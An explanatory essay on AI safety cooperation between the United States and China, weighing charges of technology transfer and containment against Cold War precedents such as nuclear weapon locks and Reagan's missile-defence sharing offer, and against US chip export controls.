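# AI safety cooperation between rival states: technology transfer, containment, and the case for sharing defensive capability

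## What transfer, containment and capability sharing mean

AI safety cooperation between rival states is joint work by governments, companies or scholars on both sides to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The rivals are nearly always the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Their most capable systems are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The case for cooperation rests on dangers that cross borders. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to AI-assisted cyber-attacks, the misuse of biology by small groups, and the chance that one government mistakes a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack. Xiao's proposed remedies include joint discussions on how to test models for safety.

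Even a proposal that modest faces two opposite objections. Suppose each side showed the other how it checks whether a new model can break into a computer network. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, a test that measures skill at cyber-attack could also help to train that skill into a model. Sharing the test could therefore give a rival some offensive capability. On the Chinese side, the offer itself could arouse suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television, has cautioned that Washington might use safety talks as one more way to contain Chinese technology, as The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reported.

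The harshest language on both sides is about larger issues than tests. When David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, warned against moves that would "just hand the whole ball game to China", he was talking about slowing AI development in return for promises nobody could verify, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) shows. RAND's commentary favours talking to China on carefully chosen subjects. The state-run Global Times published *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) within a week of its own editorial calling an American safety proposal "packed with containment provisions". So the objectors do not reject cooperation altogether. The charges that a proposal gives China an advantage and that it contains China could both be right, or both wrong, and nobody can tell which until the terms are defined.

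### Transfer

Technology transfer occurs when a rival receives knowledge, goods or access that lets it build or use a capability it lacked. One can check a claim of transfer by comparing what the rival could do before and after.

Whether sharing a test for dangerous AI models counts as a transfer depends on whether the recipient already has access to it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, in which the model must try to turn each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, so Moonshot already has access to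 it, and an American official who sent it to the company would transfer nothing.

Other tests are private. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, earlier in 2026, its tests included PortBench, a set of software engineering tasks it had built internally. Sending PortBench to DeepSeek would transfer some capability, because the company could train a model on the tasks to make it better at programming. The gain would probably be modest, since a test is small compared with everything else a lab trains on. Training on the tasks would also spoil the test, because a high score might then show only that the model had seen the questions.

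China's researchers are skilled and would sooner or later find most of what American researchers know, so keeping a secret may only delay them. RAND concedes that this objection to its own caution has some truth, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress in the leading labs speeds up. A transfer is therefore best measured by the time it saves the recipient. A technique that Chinese labs would have found next month is a small transfer, even if it was secret.

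Technology transfer can happen without anyone's consent. Spies steal, researchers read each other's blog posts, and a company can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Capability sharing is the narrower case in which one state deliberately gives another the use of an AI capability or the means to build it. The capability may be defensive, meaning that the giver supplies it for protection, such as finding and repairing flaws in one's own software. It can still do harm, because anyone who has it can also use it to find flaws to exploit.

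### What can pass between states

An AI model consists largely of a file of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly running text, code and other data through it on specialised chips and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its much more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Most American developers of frontier models keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, while most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a model with published weights, which is called an open-weight model.

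| What passes | What the receiver can do afterwards | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning, such as news of an accident or a software flaw | Guard against that danger | No |
| A procedure, such as a scheme for reporting incidents | Oversee its own developers better | No |
| A safety technique, such as a test or a training method | Build a model that is easier to control, and perhaps more capable | No |
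| Use of a model on the giver's computers | Whatever the model can do, within the giver's limits | Yes, though saved outputs remain |
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the model, and remove its safeguards | No |
| Chips | Train or run models of its own choosing | Hardly, though the giver can stop further supplies |

Sharing what is in the upper rows carries less risk than sharing what is in the lower ones, but it still carries some. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require a close description of that infrastructure. Few governments would give a rival that description. Sharing procedures raises fewer difficulties, and here the United States could learn from China. When RAND's commentary appeared in January 2025,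 all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

Safety techniques are hard to classify because many are dual use, meaning they serve both safety and capability. One standard method trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which makes it better behaved but also more useful to any government, whatever its values. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can more easily work together on shared protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI systems than on tests or shared research infrastructure.

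Much of the exchange between rival states so far has been talk, and a good deal of it has been unofficial. Scholars, companies and former officials meet in Track 2 dialogues, which governments often use to prepare official talks. Xiao reports that the Chinese and American participants have discussed loss of control over AI systems, cyber-attack and biological risk, and have spent time clarifying each other's terms. Participants do not exchange model weights or chips at these meetings, but they can still accidentally reveal something valuable.

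### Relative gains and the size of the American lead

A state may refuse an exchange that makes it safer because it cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. If American labs are seven months ahead, a joint project that saves each side a month of work leaves that lead unchanged, but an exchange of tests that saves only the Chinese labs a month cuts it to six. Although the Americans lose nothing they had, an official who counts relative gains will still refuse the exchange. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks reasoning this way about the pace of development. He said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts."

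That calculation leaves out the possibility that the exchange also lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both countries. If it does, giving up a month of lead may be worthwhile. The refusal makes sense only after someone has estimated both the lost lead and the reduction in risk.

A state also has to know how long its lead is. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed by about eight months. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, the flagship of the American company Anthropic until June, in a popular ranking of text models. But when UK AISI and CAISI then tested K3 on attacking a simulated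 corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. By November the best open-weight model for cyber work was GLM-5.3, also Chinese, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed six to seven months behind closed models. Late that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on another broad index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and suggested that the gap might widen to nine months.

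Some Chinese sources give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. A Fudan University digest of an international report gives 2.7 per cent for March, on one ranking. These figures do not contradict the estimates in months, because a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just under 145, a difference of 5 per cent. An older OpenAI model, o3, had already passed 145 in April, so that 5 per cent difference corresponded to a lag of more than seven months.

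Seven months may also be too short an estimate of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. It also cites an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. A reasonable estimate of the lead at the end of 2026 is six to nine months, with wide uncertainty.

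### Containment

Containment is a policy meant to hold back a rival's overall technological or economic rise, not just to block a specific danger. Purposes are harder to observe than capabilities, so an accusation of containment is harder to check than one of transfer. Still, a government acting against a specific danger should name the danger, relax the measure once the danger has passed, and be willing to follow the same rules itself. Yuyuan Tantian made that last point before the September 2026 summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, when it demanded that Washington first show that its safety rules bind American companies equally.

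Another sign of containment is a restriction with no stopping point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes a trip to Washington where several people argued that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down. Qian reports that nobody could say clearly how big the lead should be, and that the policies on offer implied "the larger, the better". This evidence comes from one trip, and the people Qian met did give a safety reason for wanting the lead. But the effects of keeping the lead as large as possible are hard to distinguish from those of holding China back in general. American chip controls raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

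One measure can be both transfer and containment. Suppose Washington gave Beijing its unpublished cyber tests and asked in return that neither country publish the weights of any model that scores above a certain mark. Chinese labs could train on the tests, so critics in Washington could fairly call the deal transfer. The ban would apply to both countries on paper, but it would fall mostly on Chinese companies, because they are the ones that publish their best models. If American negotiators had chosen the ban for that reason, critics in Beijing could fairly call it containment. If they had chosen it because criminals can strip the safeguards from a published model, it would burden China without being containment. Now suppose the two governments only agreed to run ExploitBench on their own new models and warn each other when a model did alarmingly well. This would be neither transfer nor containment,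 because neither country would learn how to build anything or have to slow down, though each would learn a little about the other's progress.

Even well-intentioned steps can alarm a rival state, because it cannot see the intentions behind them. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which then takes steps that alarm the first. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that proposed slowing the development of frontier models to make time for safety work. Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports the newspaper's claim that the true aim was to curb China's development. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) helps to explain the suspicion. Chinese companies and policymakers tend to think that runaway AI progress is a long way off,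 so an urgent request to slow down looks as though it must have some other motive. Chinese labs meanwhile try to go faster to close the gap, which people in Washington can cite as a reason for not slowing down. The example is not a pure one, because Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and said openly that the United States should slow China's progress, which gave the newspaper's claim some basis.

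Four questions apply to any case of sharing between rivals, whether it happened or was only proposed. The first is what the receiver got, or would have got, and what it could newly do as a result. The second is who objected, and whether they called it transfer or containment. The third is whether they were right, judging by what the receiver later built or how the measure worked in practice. The fourth is which conditions made the difference: whether the giver could withdraw what it gave, whether both sides had to obey the same rule, or how far ahead the giver was at the time.

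## Cold War precedents: shared weapon locks and an offer to share missile defence

During the Cold War the United States twice tried to interest the Soviet Union in technology that might make both countries safer. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described a coded lock for nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviets would build something like it. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a shield against nuclear missiles, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told him he could not take the offer seriously. RAND's commentary on AI cites the lock as a precedent for making a competitor safer. The shield is a less encouraging precedent but in one way a closer one, because Reagan was offering a military capability and not just a precaution.

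### A coded lock, and a speech about it

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. A higher authority holds the code, so the crew with the weapon cannot use it on its own initiative. The earliest locks were fairly crude combination devices. Later designs sit deep inside the warhead, where a thief would struggle to bypass them, and they shut down after too many wrong guesses.

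The Americans developed the lock because they were worried about their own nuclear weapons. By 1960 they had stationed many of these with NATO allies in Europe. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody, but members of Congress who toured the bases late that year found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covers both American and allied forces, including weapons still to be sent to Europe.

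The United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a speech to an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The speech was public, so Soviet officials could read it. The idea could also reach Moscow more quietly through the Pugwash conferences, unofficial arms control meetings that began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both countries.

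McNaughton gave the Soviets the concept and let them know that the Americans thought it worth paying for. He shared no circuit diagrams, hardware or codes, so Soviet engineers still had to design their own locks, which they eventually did. It is hard to say how much they owed to the Americans, because Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to prevent a colonel from starting a nuclear war. Measured by the time it saved the Soviets, the transfer was small. It also gave them nothing that would increase a missile's range or destructive power.

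### Why Moscow, and not Beijing or Islamabad?

The United States later had chances to help China and Pakistan in the same way, but held back. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the difference depends on how much sensitive detail the giver must reveal for the technology to be useful, and on whether the experts on the two sides already know each other.

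Sharing technical detail takes more trust than sharing an idea. If the idea alone is enough, one side can explain it in a speech without trusting anyone in the audience. But a modern lock is part of the warhead. To help another country fit one, American engineers would have to discuss how the parts of a warhead are arranged, and the other side would have to reveal something about its own. Each would also learn where a lock of that kind is weak. Engineers who have worked together for years have some sense of what they can safely discuss and whether the other side's questions are innocent. If they lack that experience, their governments will probably forbid the conversation.

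*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces scientific cooperation between the United States and China to the political opening of the early 1970s. Cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed soon afterwards. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes China as a latecomer in all these fields and the United States as pre-eminent. Most of that work was civilian. The two countries' weapons laboratories started a regular exchange only in the mid-1990s, when American locks were already much more intricate than the ones McNaughton had described. In 1999 a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchange ended. An official who then proposed discussing the inside of a warhead with Chinese weapons scientists would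 have found little support in Washington.

Cooperation on guarding nuclear material lasted longer. Fences, guards and detectors are easier to discuss than weapon locks because neither side has to describe how its weapons work. The two governments opened a joint training and research centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official work, though Chinese and American experts held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

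Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear material detectors. The administration also debated sharing permissive action links, which lock a weapon against unauthorised use, but decided that the law prevented it. The Pakistanis also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Washington turn their weapons off.

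McNaughton had not faced the legal problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. It recognises five nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union and China but not Pakistan. A lock on a weapon Pakistan already has arguably does not help it acquire anything, but a cautious lawyer would understandably advise against supplying one.

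Ding's explanation fits all three countries, but so would a simpler one based on the amount of sensitive detail involved, which was slight in the Soviet case and considerable in the other two. The ties between experts might therefore have made no difference. Russia in the 1990s is a better test of whether those ties matter.

| Receiver | Sensitive detail required | Ties between weapons experts | What the United States did |
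|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Little | Some, through scientists' conferences | Disclosed the idea of the lock |
| Russia, 1990s | Considerable | Strong | Exchanged technical information on warhead safety and security |
| China, 1990s | Considerable | Recent, and broken off in 1999 | Held back |
| Pakistan, 2000s | Considerable | Few | Held back the lock, but paid for guards' equipment |

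American and Soviet weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, in an experiment on verifying test limits, and many of them stayed in touch after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to exchange technical information about keeping warheads safe and secure. So the need to share considerable detail did not prevent cooperation where the experts knew each other well. But Russia was then poor, fairly friendly and desperate for help with its arsenal, which may also explain why it cooperated. The Pakistani case also has two other explanations, the treaty and the fear of a hidden switch, that have little to do with whether the engineers knew each other. With only four cases, the most one can say is that ties between experts probably helped, and that a technology that needs little explanation can be shared without them. RAND concludes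 from this history that talks between Chinese and American AI experts now might make cooperation possible later.

### Would a safer weapon spend more time ready to fire?

The United States arguably should not share weapon locks even if it could do so without revealing anything. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles already has good protection against unauthorised launch, because a rogue officer would need to get hold of both. China and Pakistan have generally kept their weapons this way in peacetime. With reliable locks, their generals might feel able to keep the warheads mounted and ready.

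Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 1 in 10,000 when warheads are in storage, 1 in 100 when they are mounted without locks, and 1 in 1,000 when they are mounted with locks. The lock cuts the risk by a factor of ten for a country that was going to mount its warheads anyway, but raises it by the same factor for a country that mounts them only because it has the lock. A lock also doesn't prevent a launch by a leader who believes a false alarm and gives the order with the correct code, a danger that also grows when weapons are ready to fire.

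Kennedy's order gives the objection a little support, because it provided locks for weapons that the United States had not yet sent to Europe, making the locks and the further spread of the weapons part of the same plan. But NATO wanted those weapons in Europe for other reasons and would probably have got them without locks. The objection had even less force against helping Moscow, which was building up a force of ready-to-launch missiles regardless of what the Americans told it. The objection is strongest for a small arsenal in storage, so it is a better reason for withholding help from Pakistan than it would have been for keeping quiet with Moscow in 1962. Better AI safety methods might similarly encourage a developer to release a more dangerous model.

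### What Reagan offered

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Each superpower had relied on the other's fear of retaliation to keep it safe, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that retaliation would stay possible. Reagan thought this arrangement barbaric and wanted to replace it.

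To Soviet planners, a missile shield looked like part of a plan to strike first. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still protect a country that had already destroyed most of its enemy's warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other side launches everything it has, 900 warheads get through. But if the side with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100.

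Reagan offered to share missile defence with Gorbachev at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the summits, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible and feared that a working shield would give the United States a first-strike advantage.

The offer was strange because Washington had spent years worrying about this sort of transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) relays CIA disclosures that Soviet and East European spies had acquired enough American technology to threaten national security. The CIA expected computer designs and software to be among their next targets, and a missile shield would need a lot of both.

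It was also never clear what sharing meant. One version appears in defence secretary Caspar Weinberger's notes from a White House meeting in June 1986, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Memorandum for the Record*. In these notes Reagan wants to finish the shield, invite the Soviets to watch the tests, and then tell them that deployment depends on the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. The Soviets and the rest of the world would get the defence only after those weapons were gone, as protection against some third country that cheated.

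The two leaders met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. The American note-taker, Tom Simons, recorded the first afternoon in a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Reagan said he would immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of the shield, alongside the elimination of ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet Union did not intend to build such a system and would respond differently. Reagan suggested that both sides go ahead, and that if the Soviets came up with something better, they could give it to the Americans.

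Gorbachev then said he could not take the president seriously about sharing. The United States would not let the Soviets have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even "milk factories", he said, so sharing the products of high technology would be a second American Revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

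The complaint about milk factories may have been rhetorical, but the one about oil equipment was fair. Reagan had suspended licences for selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union in December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law. He was now promising to give the same country what might be the most advanced weapons system in the world.

The next morning Reagan went further. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he proposed a binding treaty to share research and said the United States would keep to it out of self-interest, because technology that everyone had would threaten no one. He also compared the shield to a gas mask, saying that people had kept their masks after countries outlawed poison gas following the First World War, and were right to, because the gas came back. Gorbachev was more interested in the ABM Treaty. He wanted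 both sides to promise to stay in it for ten years and to keep work on space defences inside the laboratory, so that neither could act secretly while they were destroying their missiles.

In Klein's account for History.com, the summit came down to that word, "laboratory". The disagreement over sharing did not cause the final break. The State Department's *Additional Guidance for Defense and Space Negotiating Group* (1986), a telegram to American negotiators in Geneva, contains the last proposals. Neither of the two American texts from the final afternoon, which came closest to becoming an agreement, mentions sharing. They say that either side could deploy defences after ten years, with the ballistic missiles gone. The telegram adds that an earlier proposal, from Reagan's July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, still stood, and that letter had included an offer to share.

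### What Reagan's own side thought

Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share missile defence. A historian writing for War on the Rocks at first doubted that the president wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but changed his mind after 20 years of reading the records. The people who had to turn the offer into a plan found it harder to deal with.

In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the defences in space. Officials from several agencies studied the idea and rejected it. John Poindexter, then the national security adviser, explained why to Reagan in July 1986 in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets*. Depending on the details, joint control might let the Soviets secretly disable the system, or teach them enough to design ways of beating it. Poindexter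 also listed three tests for any other scheme, which seem difficult to meet together: it would have to convince the Soviets that the United States was not seeking superiority, comply with American policy on technology transfer, and offer no opening for countermeasures.

The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records that officials were still arguing about sharing missile defence in February 1987. Reagan now wanted an international shield that would fire at any ballistic missile, with an international group to monitor the work. Weinberger liked the "high moral position" this would give the United States, but checked that they would not wait for Soviet agreement, and Reagan replied, "Hell no!" Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, predicted that the Soviets would fill the international group with people they could influence. Weinberger said the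 idea of sharing had always badly frightened some people.

George Shultz, the secretary of state, reminded his colleagues that the offer was to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". By benefits he meant a world without ballistic missiles. Four months earlier, Reagan had told Gorbachev that nobody would feel threatened if everyone had access to the technology. Reagan and Shultz described the offer differently, so it is understandable that Gorbachev did not know what he would get.

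Two days later Frank Carlucci, who had replaced Poindexter, described the main difficulty in *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense*. He imagined an international body in charge of sensors and interceptors in space. It would run test launches to prove that the system fired at everyone's missiles and let peaceful rockets through. But the Soviets would believe this only if they could check that nobody had rigged the system, and for that they would probably need to see its computer programs and command arrangements. Anyone who had seen those could work out how to defeat the shield. The Soviets would also learn a good deal about the satellites that warned the United States of an attack. Reagan still approved further study.

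The allies were also uneasy because Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack by the larger Soviet armies, and the plan ended in the abolition of those weapons. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the February meeting that Europeans still needed them, and Weinberger agreed that Europeans would not be happy with an international shield. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, rejected Reagan's ultimate goal, although she signed Britain up for the research.

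### Why a lock was easier to share than a shield

The obvious difference is the effect on the military balance. Unlike a lock, a shield might help a country win a war, at least if that country got it first, as the Americans were certain to do. Reagan's reply was reasonable: the two sides would eliminate their ballistic missiles before anyone deployed a shield, leaving no first strike to worry about. Gorbachev told him at Reykjavik that SDI was "not of military concern" to the Soviet Union, though he may have been bluffing. Either way, the military balance cannot be the whole explanation, because Reagan's sequence would have dealt with much of the problem if Gorbachev had trusted him to stick to it.

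The National Security Archive (2006), which published many of the Reykjavik records, concludes that a deal to abolish nuclear weapons needed an exceptional level of trust that neither side had yet developed. McNaughton's speech needed no trust, because the Soviets had the information as soon as he gave it. Reagan was offering a shield that did not exist, and Poindexter admitted in June 1986 that it would not be ready before Reagan left office. A later president would have to keep the promise, with money from a later Congress. A treaty would have helped, but the United States could withdraw from it. Gorbachev could therefore believe that Reagan was sincere and still reasonably expect never to receive the shield.

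The trade bans gave Gorbachev more reason to doubt Reagan's offer because they were evidence of how Washington normally behaved. Reagan could have lifted some of them. If American companies had been selling the Soviets oil drills and machine tools in 1986, Gorbachev would have lost his best argument and might have found a promise to share missile defence a little easier to believe. He would still have had reason to doubt it, because selling drills is a much smaller step than giving away missile defence software.

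Carlucci's problem would have remained even between governments that trusted each other fairly well. The Soviets could build a lock and choose the codes without further American help. With a shared shield, they would have to rely on American equipment without knowing whether it would work against American missiles, or else inspect it closely enough to learn how to defeat it. An idea that the receiver can implement itself is much easier to accept than a finished device from a rival, even when the device is only a lock. The Pakistanis faced a smaller version of the Soviet choice when they worried about a hidden switch.

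Of these explanations, Carlucci's seems the most important. More trust and freer trade would have made the offer more believable, but after more than a year of study, American officials still had no plan for sharing the shield that they were willing to carry out.

### How far the analogy carries over to AI

A country can describe a weapon lock without explaining how to build a better bomb, but many AI safety methods are dual use. RAND therefore suggests that cooperating with China on rules for managing risk or reporting accidents may be safer than cooperating on technical matters.

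Software is also easy to copy. After McNaughton's speech, Soviet engineers still had to design locks, manufacture them and install them in each weapon. A working AI safety tool might be running in a rival's laboratory on the day it arrives, and in many other places soon afterwards. Such rapid spread is a clear advantage over the Cold War technologies when a method only prevents accidents, but it is dangerous when a tool finds flaws in software, because an attacker can use the same copy. Copying does remove one of the obstacles that defeated Reagan's offer, since the giver can hand over an existing tool that the receiver can run alone. If the giver keeps the tool on its own computers to prevent copying, the receiver again has to worry about a hidden switch.

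AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. The idea of a coded lock was useful in 1962 and still is, so one speech could do lasting good, but a method for controlling today's AI models may not work on the models of two years from now. Rivals who wanted to keep each other safe would have to keep talking. This makes acquaintance between their experts more valuable than it was for the lock, but it also gives each side more chances to reveal a secret by accident. Those secrets would lose their value quickly, though. A warhead design that leaked in 1985 could still help a rival in 1995, while a training method that leaks this year may be of little use to anyone by the end of next year.

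## US chip export controls and China's charge of containment

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to listed foreign users. A Chinese official can cite them in response to an American proposal on AI safety, much as Gorbachev at Reykjavik cited the ban on oil drilling equipment.

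### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and they need one for some slower chips too.

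The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. BIS rejects nearly all of them under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review it considers the buyer and the order and may approve the sale.

The rules also apply outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The United States also needs its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Dutch export restrictions keep them out of China.

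In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued to a Senate subcommittee that chips are the best point of pressure on China. China has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States. Computing power is the only main requirement for AI development that it is seriously short of. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Nvidia does in the opposite one.

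### From the first ban to the H200

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, as BIS recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It restricted only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, which brought those versions under the controls. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and put 140 more organisations on its list of restricted buyers.

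The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for close allies, and it also covered the weights of some AI models. The chip industry and several allies protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for 18 months.

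Meanwhile Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was under 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence too. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer to ask whether the H20 contained a hidden way to disable it. Nvidia said it did not, but the regulators still discouraged companies from buying the chip. Pakistani officials had similarly worried that American weapon locks might hide a way to disable their weapons.

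In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. BIS implemented this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. That limit is just high enough to include AMD's rival MI325X, at 20,919. The seller must show that the exports will not delay chips for American customers, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. The US government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*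 (2026).

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the main obstacle was Beijing's own import approvals. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, put the number of chips waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had each received around 10,000.

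Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. At the street price of a year earlier, that would buy only about 64,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. Some of those chips may still be unsold, or the estimate may be too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the licensed shipments altogether. The company did not give a reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

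### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia became leading importers of American AI chips in the mid-2020s, partly because their data centres served Chinese customers. The new rule is meant to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. If the customer refuses to say who rents the chips, the seller must generally assume that the sale needs a licence.

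| Chip | TPP | Number needed to pass 12 million | Policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

The limit is low for a company that wants to train a frontier model. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 758 H200s would take about five months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1, and seven years to match its estimate for GPT-5. A Chinese start-up could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a small or specialised model without anyone needing a licence.

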